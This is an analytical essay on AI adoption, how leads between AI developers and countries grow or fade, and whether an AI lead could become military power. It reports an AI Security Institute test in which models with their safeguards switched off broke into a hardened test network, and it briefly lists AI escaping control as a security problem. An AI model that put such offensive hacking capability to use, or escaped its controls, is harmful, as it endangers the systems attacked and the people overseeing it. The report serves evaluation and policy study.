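The evidence on jobs is more suggestive. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from firms not hiring. AI might explain part of it, but so might higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Other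 causes are more likely to explain the start of the decline, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023.

The size of the gap depends on which years count as normal. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 2015–19 trend and finds a gap twice as large. Comparing industries is more useful for finding AI's effect. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. We would expect this if AI were replacing junior workers, but the industries that use AI most may also have hired the most people during the pandemic.

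### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers. An independent study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (reported in TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). In its own analysis of 271 million miles, Waymo found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (reported in Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

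California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026 and called their behaviour there an imminent hazard. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of them had driven into an active construction closure near San Francisco. The state had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's fixes had not solved the problem. Potter also reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a Waymo had tried to pass a police traffic break.

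The low crash rate and the ban are compatible because the rate averages over every mile, most of them uneventful, while the regulator was worried about one uncommon situation that kept recurring. Rare dangers also take many miles to show up in an average. An accident that happens once in 100 million miles would probably have occurred only two or three times in all the driving Waymo analysed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite resistance to driverless cars, despite their better safety record, as an example of institutions holding back a useful technology. California's freeway ban is a less clear example, because the cars had repeatedly failed at something human drivers usually manage. The rules limited how far the service could spread, but the state might not have acted if the cars had been more capable. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California's order did not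 apply. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. Rides on city streets continued.

### How fast adoption has been

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 used AI by late 2024, a larger share than used personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. The comparison with computers somewhat favors AI, because most people already owned a device that could run a chatbot. By late 2024, programmers in the United States were also writing about a third of new software functions with AI's help, according to a study described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

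Firms have adopted AI quickly but not deeply. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

AI agents might still need less reorganisation than electric motors did. The company that He and colleagues studied had no machinery to scrap, and it doubled its merged output in ten months, whereas American factories took about four decades to adopt the motor. When human review became a bottleneck, the company automated much of it, which supports the argument that AI can help with its own adoption. But this is easiest in software, because an agent can do the work without touching anything physical and a company can usually reverse a bad change.

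### Slow adoption and fast research

AI companies already use their own models for research, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Their researchers may still face the kind of bottleneck Demirer and colleagues found, but a company can reorganise one research department much sooner than a whole economy can reorganise.

A company with a few thousand employees could double the pace of its research without visibly changing national productivity. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this may already have happened. So while ordinary growth is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, it is very weak evidence about whether one developer or country will pull ahead.

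AI research depends partly on wider adoption for its funding. The research needs chips, which AI companies buy with income from customers and money from investors who expect more customers. Furman puts current spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year. If firms kept using AI only lightly, investors might eventually stop paying for this expansion, which would slow the research. A software intelligence explosion would be less affected by a loss of investment, since it would not need new chips.

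### What would count against each view

Productivity growth of about 4 percent a year for three years, nearly twice the long-run average, would be strong evidence against the view that economic transformation takes decades. The gains would have to appear in regulated and physical industries, such as health care and construction, as well as in software. A smaller rise would be ambiguous, since growth already increased by 0.8 percentage points after 2019 for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Repeating the study by Demirer and colleagues could give an earlier warning. If releases and the use of new apps rose as fast as the amount of code, the human bottlenecks would be disappearing.

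If models kept improving and firms used them heavily, but output per hour still grew by only about 2 percent a year, that would be strong evidence against rapid transformation. The test requires heavy use because low growth with light use could mean only that the change had not started. Economists would also have to allow a few years for firms to reorganise, because firms pay staff to redesign their work before they see the benefit. Forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 did not predict a productivity boom in 2026, so this year's figures count little against them. If AI did reach that level in 2027 and firms adopted it widely, similar figures in the early 2030s would count heavily against the expectation of rapid transformation.

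## Whether a lead grows or fades

A lead lasts only if rivals are slow to copy the leader, and so far they have been fairly quick. The top position among American companies has changed hands every few months, and the best Chinese models have usually been less than a year behind. But people did most of the research in this period, so the pattern may not hold once AI does it. The gap between American and Chinese models also widened again in late 2026.

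### How often the leaders change places

Epoch AI gives a release date for each model on its capability index, so readers can trace which company led and for how long. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI and Google took the lead from each other four times.

| Leader | Model that took the lead | Score | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
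| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.2 | 10 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.7 | At least 12 weeks |

Anthropic never led in these months, but in February its Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.6 points below a model that OpenAI released on the same day. On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic had the top-scoring model in June and December 2026.

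The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, so some of the changes may be noise. If so, the companies were nearly level, which is also poor evidence for a self-reinforcing lead.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of how far followers lag concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are mostly Chinese, although some Chinese companies also keep models closed. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, Epoch AI compared Chinese and US models instead and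 found an average lag of seven months since 2023.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) report lags for particular abilities, which are mostly longer:

| Ability | Who measured it | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, reported by Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
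| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage of the score, which is much less informative because the percentage depends on the test and shrinks as the leader approaches the maximum score. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent. Two months later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 percent.

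One strong release can also change how large a lead appears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Interconnects called it clearly the strongest open model ever released. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, even though Moonshot had chosen which ones to publish. The results also don't contradict Amodei's estimate, which was about hacking.

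By December, Chinese models had dropped out of the Artificial Analysis top ten. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 4 points in January and 18 points on 8 December. Part of the increase may come from a new version of the index, which gives 60 percent of the weight to non-public questions. But the final increase, from 12 points to 18, came from new models, which raised the best American score by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1 in little more than a month.

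Measuring a lag in months has its own weakness, because it only shows how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached a score that an OpenAI model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 was nine points higher. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long a Chinese company would need to reach Fable 5's score. Suppose a leader improves by two points a month and is eight points ahead. It passed the follower's level four months ago, but a follower that improves by one point a month needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. So when the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't, the lag understates how long catching up will take.

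### How knowledge reaches a rival

Followers usually have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To keep up, such companies have to get more out of each chip, which they can do partly by learning from the leaders.

Companies that are behind can copy the leader's ideas, because researchers read papers, talk to each other and change employers. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a company can then invest in reproducing it with some confidence. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several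 times less computation.

Leaders benefit from copying ideas too, since they read followers' papers and can study open models in detail. Higher pay also helps them attract staff. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A company that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, which may take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do their own research despite copying.

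A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is usually called distillation. This takes surprisingly little data, and developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Smaller distilled models lose more of the original's ability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 80 percent, a distilled model that takes about as much computation to run scored 73 percent, and a very small one scored 29 percent.

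Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. As a rough calculation, suppose the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year because it uses four times the computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient. A rival with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the computation would be about 11 months behind. If distillation cut the computation it needed by a factor of four, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, or between four and five months. That is close to the lag Epoch AI measured for open models, though this may be a coincidence. In Interconnects' view, distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot's own research must have made up more of the difference.

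New methods may make the gap open and close repeatedly. The research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into eras of scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, each era began when a leading company found a new method and pulled ahead, and the others then worked out what it had done. A wide gap in December 2026 could, on this account, be the early part of another cycle.

Governments and leading companies can obstruct all of these channels. A company can stop publishing, block customers who collect outputs in bulk, or keep its best model for its own staff. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment since October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese companies partly get around these controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American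 developer has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. Ahmed (2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

A nine-month lead would still be within the range of the past few years. Automated research would bring a bigger change, because a company with ten times the chips can run far more AI researchers. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computation stays the same.

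### Why the private gap may be wider

Public rankings cover only released models and rely mostly on public tests. Both limits probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares results across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 on the private ones. The Chinese models fell in Artificial Analysis's ranking as it moved towards private questions, which fits such tuning.

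Leading companies also don't release everything they have. If the leader uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. If the follower also delays, the public lag is off by only the difference between the two delays. Outsiders can't correct for this because companies rarely say when they finished training a model. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

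The gap between companies' best internal models matters most for self-improvement, because a company can use its best model for its own research without releasing it. Keeping the model internal also prevents rivals from distilling it. But the leader gives up income by delaying release, and close competition among American companies makes the delay expensive.

### A model of two economies

The record of catching up shows how fast leads have faded so far, but not what would make one grow. Sytsma addresses this in the RAND report with a model of two economies, a leader and a follower, which could each be a country or a group of allies. It tracks three gaps between them:

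- The technology gap, Δ*x*, is the difference in how productive a unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- The deployment gap, Δ*z*, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses.
- The hardware gap, Δ*h*, is the difference in chips, data centres and power for running AI.

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so a gap of zero means that they are equal. After the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

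change in Δ*x* = λ*x* Δ*x* + β Δ*z*

change in Δ*z* = ρ Δ*x* + λ*z* Δ*z*

change in Δ*h* = μ Δ*y* + λ*h* Δ*h*

The λ terms describe what each gap does by itself. If λ*x* is −0.14, imitation halves the technology gap in about five years. If λ*x* is positive, the gap widens by itself because better AI helps to build better AI. The other terms are feedbacks. β measures how much wide use of AI improves an economy's technology, ρ measures how much use rises as technology improves, and μ measures how much of an income gap, Δ*y*, turns into hardware. When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, a further term limits deployment, and β multiplies Δ*h* instead of Δ*z*.

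With plenty of hardware, a gap fades only if both of these hold:

λ*x* + λ*z* < 0 and βρ < λ*x* λ*z*

The second condition compares the loop between technology and use with the forces that close the two gaps. Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the three shown below, the sum of λ*x* and λ*z* is negative.

| Example | λ*x* and λ*z* | β | ρ | βρ | λ*x* λ*z* | The gap, with plenty of hardware |
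|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Fades |
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows |

In the flywheel example, either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, but together each widens the other so strongly that both double every year. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader with twice the follower's productivity would have 4 times as much after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three.

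If hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the condition for the gap to grow becomes that βμ is greater than λ*x*(λ*h* + μ). In the flywheel example the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gap still grows, but it takes four and a half years to double instead of one. In the stable-gap example they are 0.01 and 0.015, so the gap fades, with a half-life of about 32 years. The shortage prevents the lead from growing in this case, but the lead could still last for decades.

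Sytsma applies the distinction between the three gaps to DeepSeek, whose R1 model seemed in January 2025 to show that China had caught up. A country can match its rival's best model and still have fewer data centres and use AI much less.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random ones. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

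| Head start | Investment | Gap fades | Gap grows, but income ratio stays below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap faded in about 20 percent of all runs, and the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in about half. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

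Making the head start eight times as long hardly changed how often the gap faded, because in the equations whether a gap grows depends only on the parameters. The size of the lead affects only how soon the gap becomes large. Real followers might behave differently, since a country two years behind might abandon its own AI industry or try much harder to catch up.

Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. These runs took about ten years on average, and the fastest took about three. Of the 82 runs that reached the gap without self-reinforcing technology, 80 did so by reinvesting income in hardware, typically after about 14.5 years. Only two did so solely through the loop between technology and use, because a hardware shortage usually limited wide deployment.

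Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, research and infrastructure together, while "ecosystem containment" restricts where the leader's AI can spread. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared within 20 years.

| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
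|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped when the technology was self-reinforcing, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small averted about 25 percent of the extreme outcomes. The model doesn't explain how an economy with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions. It would have to control something the leader needs and can't replace.

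### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ*x* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so the draw alone made technology self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs. In those runs the gap could hardly fade, because λ*z* is always negative, which makes λ*x* λ*z* negative, and βρ can't be smaller than that.

Separating the runs by the sign of λ*x* is more informative. About 2,500 should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of these, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative value. More than half of these faded, and only 82, or about 5 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. The model's figure is therefore 78 percent for someone who thinks AI research will reinforce itself across a whole economy, and about 5 percent for someone who thinks imitation will outweigh this effect. The headline result of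 "about half" averages the two, weighted by the range Sytsma chose.

The top of that range comes from a short calculation. It starts from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software efficiency, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the old rate. Half of software progress is assumed to matter for technology in general, and a quarter of the speed-up never to spread to the follower:

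0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. People who expect AI to spread among rivals dispute the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed, the result would be about 0.1, and if all of it spread, zero. The model can work out the consequences of slow diffusion, but whether diffusion is slow is largely assumed from the start.

The model also misapplies the number. The calculation gives a steady rate at which the leader pulls away, but λ*x* makes the gap grow in proportion to its own size. Suppose the leader's technology begins 2.7 times as good as the follower's, a logarithmic gap of 1. If the gap widens by a steady 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is 33 times as good after five years. If the gap instead grows in proportion to its size at a rate of 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is nearly 200,000 times as good. A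 real intelligence explosion could produce this ever-faster separation, but the calculation doesn't establish that it would.

The measured lags allow a rough check on the value of λ*x*. If it were 0.5 and no other forces acted, a technology gap would grow about 2.5-fold between mid-2024 and early 2026, the midpoints of the two periods Epoch AI compared. At a steady rate of progress, a three-month lag would have grown to about seven months, but the measured lag grew to four. A value near 0.5 is therefore implausible for those years, though this is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

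The denial tests have a similar weakness. Strong denial lowers λ*x* by only 0.06, so it can't stop technology from reinforcing itself unless λ*x* was already below 0.06. The low success rate of 11.5 percent therefore depends heavily on how much Sytsma assumed denial could do. The 92.8 percent figure is based on just over 80 runs.

Sytsma lists other limits:

- The parameters stay constant however large the gap becomes. If followers learned faster as they fell further behind, which Sytsma considers a natural extension, a runaway gap could level off at some large but finite size.
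- There are only two economies, with no allies or neutral countries that might buy from both or share technology with the follower.
- AI can replace people in every task and reliably does what its owners want. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage is still possible if AI and people are imperfect substitutes, but the gap may grow at a different rate.
- The model measures income, and a country with a hundred times its rival's income would still need to turn it into political or military power.

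The simulations therefore support the claim that a lead can compound in several ways, some of which don't require an intelligence explosion. They provide almost no evidence about how likely each way is.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Sytsma cites Tom Davidson's 2025 argument that the country leading in AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Countries have grown at roughly constant rates in recent history, so those growing at the same rate have stayed about the same size relative to each other. Davidson thinks growth would instead keep accelerating once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, because output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output.

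If growth accelerates, a country that stays the same number of years behind another can still fall further behind in output, as in the example of two cars on a ramp. Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path, and one starts with an economy 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If the delay is still 14 years once growth has sped up so much that output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the follower's output.

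Trade complicates this because countries that trade freely grow together, which makes the trading bloc the relevant unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, everyone else could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Davidson thinks AI might take the United States past half by itself, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If US output grew by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would exceed 70 percent. But Britain started from about 1 percent and took four centuries, so the comparison is a weak basis for a forecast.

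No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on machines and factories in several countries. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut output everywhere by two thirds, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and rapid growth would soon make up for the loss. A credible threat to stop trading might also be enough to win it better terms. This assumes that its voters and companies would accept a severe but short fall in income in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later.

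Davidson is more convinced by the objection that the technology would spread to other countries. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, train on an AI's outputs or learn from a public announcement. The leading country's own companies would also help spread it. Most of the world's factories and workers are abroad, and AI is worth most when it can direct them. An American company might earn a lot by teaching a German factory to build advanced robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many sales that make the country richer.

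One reply to Davidson was that copying would be far too slow. If only one country had superintelligent AI, engineers elsewhere would have to reverse-engineer its products at human speed, and each product would be obsolete before they understood it. Once AI did the research, fewer people could also leak secrets or change employers. Davidson answered that other countries could use their own AI to copy. But he accepted that during a software explosion, AI only six months behind might be much worse, and too weak to copy new technology in time. After the explosion levelled off, other countries would get AI nearly as good and could catch up if the building of robots and factories still had years to go.

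The outcome depends on whether factories or software grow faster, and on how quickly the software gains end. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led alliance extending its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. This scenario demands more of the leader than Sytsma's, in which a fixed part of the speed-up stays with the leader without any effort to keep it there.

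Davidson also considers how a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was briefly far ahead could claim much of the rest before rivals matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country could claim a larger share of that energy than its share of the world economy, or whether other countries would let it.

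### Signs that a lead is compounding

For a warning that a lead is starting to grow, Sytsma recommends watching how fast AI deployment expands, how much income countries invest in hardware and how much models improve through use. Four measurements would be particularly useful:

- **The lag in months on private tests, including unreleased models.** If the gap in scores grows but the lag stays at six months, progress has sped up for everyone. If the lag itself keeps growing through several rounds of new models, the leader is getting away.
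- **The time rivals need to reproduce a new method.** They took months with reasoning models. If the next important method took them two years, one of the main forces that close gaps would have weakened.
- **The value of learning from use.** A developer could train two copies of a model, one with data from customers and one without. A large and growing difference would mean that the most popular AI improves fastest.
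- **The leader's share of the world's AI chips, and where the money for them comes from.** A rising share paid for with income from AI is the hardware loop in Sytsma's model. A rising share paid for by investors could end when they lose patience.

The cost of using AI connects several of these factors. Chinese models were cheaper for most of 2026. But in December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01 per task, while Zhipu AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. If the better model is also cheaper, customers have less reason to use the follower's model, and the follower has less income to spend on chips.

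One round of releases can't show whether the widening gap of late 2026 is a compounding lead or the start of another cycle. If Chinese companies return to within a few months of the leaders during 2027, SemiAnalysis's pattern will have held again. If they fall further behind, a shortage of chips would be the simplest explanation, since the controls are meant to cause that. Self-reinforcing research would become the more likely cause if a rival with about as many chips as the leader, such as another large American company, also fell further behind with each new generation of models.

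## Whether a lead could become military power, and how rivals would respond

A country with much better AI than its rivals might still be unable to defeat them. The United States, Russia and China all arrange their nuclear forces to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities, which makes invading any of them extremely dangerous, even for a far richer country. A lead in AI could bring economic dominance without changing this. It would be decisive in a war between nuclear powers only if it let the leading country remove the threat of retaliation.

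### What a decisive weapon would have to do

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its missiles in silos and on trucks, its bombers and its submarines before the other side could use them. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most of these weapons sit in known places in peacetime. The hardest tasks would then be finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else quickly enough.

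Some weapons would probably survive, so the attacker would also need missile defences. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. Firing three at each incoming warhead would stop it 91 percent of the time, if the shots were independent. But 44 interceptors would then cover only 14 warheads, with about a one in four chance of stopping all 14.

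The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Both are enormously complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. A rival could also respond in many ways, such as using decoys, moving weapons at random, disconnecting computers from networks and finding other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon worries more that AGI might help small groups to build weapons of mass destruction or to turn a society against itself.

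pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike feasible by making known technologies much cheaper. The leader would need networks of surveillance satellites, thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. Building all this would take an estimated two to five years from the time the country's AI lead was large enough. The analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out whether any government would choose to attack.

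The building time is a serious problem for the argument, because Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months. A rival that far behind would have equally good AI long before the leader finished building. It could then build more missiles or hide them better, and pimpale accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against it. The leader would have to stay several years ahead or build much faster than pimpale expects. A government might not attack even if its calculations were favourable. A secret American study in 1983 indicated that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but the United States did not try.

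### What AI alone could supply

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND's Jim Mitre listed five problems: sudden "wonder weapons", slower shifts in the balance of power, dangerous help for non-experts, AI that escapes control, and instability during the race itself. His example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond with its own. People also often propose better planning and autonomous weapons as routes to military power. These routes differ in how much of the work is intellectual.

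| Route | What better AI supplies | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling cyberattack | Finding flaws and exploiting them | Access to isolated systems, up-to-date knowledge of the target |
| Better planning | More options, faster analysis | Good information, forces to carry out the plan |
| Autonomous weapons | Designs and control software | Factories, materials, realistic trials |
| Disarming nuclear strike | Designs, analysis of satellite images | Years of construction, and confidence without a full test |

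A cyberattack comes closest to turning intelligence directly into military power, because a developer can make as many copies of a skilled AI as its chips allow without first building a factory. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. But in his example, the attack removes only the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. A country that had lost its networks would still have its missiles, and it might interpret an attack on its command systems as the start of a nuclear war. The attacker would also struggle to know beforehand whether the attack would work everywhere at once, because defenders change their systems and keep some offline.

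Better planning can only improve how existing forces are used. An AI might find a way for an army to win with half the usual losses, but it would be guessing wherever its information about the enemy was poor. Commanders would also have to trust a plan they might not understand.

Autonomous weapons depend most on industry. Once an AI has written good software for controlling drones, copying the software costs almost nothing, but each drone still needs a motor, a battery and explosives. Engineers also have to test the drones in bad weather and against signal jamming. The country with the best AI may not be able to build the most drones. China has the stronger industrial capacity, pimpale notes, which would help it in a longer race.

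### Electricity as a military precedent

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He called it an enabler, unlike a missile or a tank. He expected military AI to spread quickly between countries if civilian companies kept developing the underlying methods. That spread might narrow the gap between the United States and its rivals.

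Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), accept the comparison with electricity but argue that such a technology can widen existing gaps between countries, because those with a strong civilian industry in it benefit most. In what they call a "general-purpose military transformation", the technology slowly improves many parts of an army or navy and also raises the productivity of the industry that supplies it.

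People in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce devastating weapons, and an 1896 publication predicted rays of destruction. Armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and aiming guns. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half of its battle fleet could direct its guns centrally. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Electricity also made mass production possible. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

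Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether industry made the difference. Russia pioneered jamming enemy radio in 1904 and had good electric mines, but it had few electrical engineers and imported essential parts. In 1914 it suffered a huge defeat by Germany at Tannenberg, where one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and the Germans could read its marching orders. Yet Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which needed fewer specialists. This makes it less likely that general poverty or a conservative military culture explains Russia's failure with electricity.

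The comparison is good evidence that a military can have excellent specialists and still fail to absorb a general-purpose technology. But it is only one case, and Ding and Dafoe caution that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its autonomy. They suggest that AI's military effects could take until around the 2050s to develop fully if they follow electricity's timetable. The effects would come sooner if AI could do much of the engineering that armies lacked in 1914. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and to cause an "immediate and total disruption" of strategy when it does.

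Their submarine example also suggests how a single weapon might spread. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. A narrow but powerful weapon developed with AI could matter much sooner than a broad transformation, but rivals might also copy it sooner, as Russia did with submarines despite its weak industry. A lasting advantage would more likely come from better AI throughout a country's armed forces and factories.

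### A sudden gain in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest test network. The network imitates a well-defended company and has no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

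| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A military target would have defenders who could notice an intruder during those 15 hours and respond.

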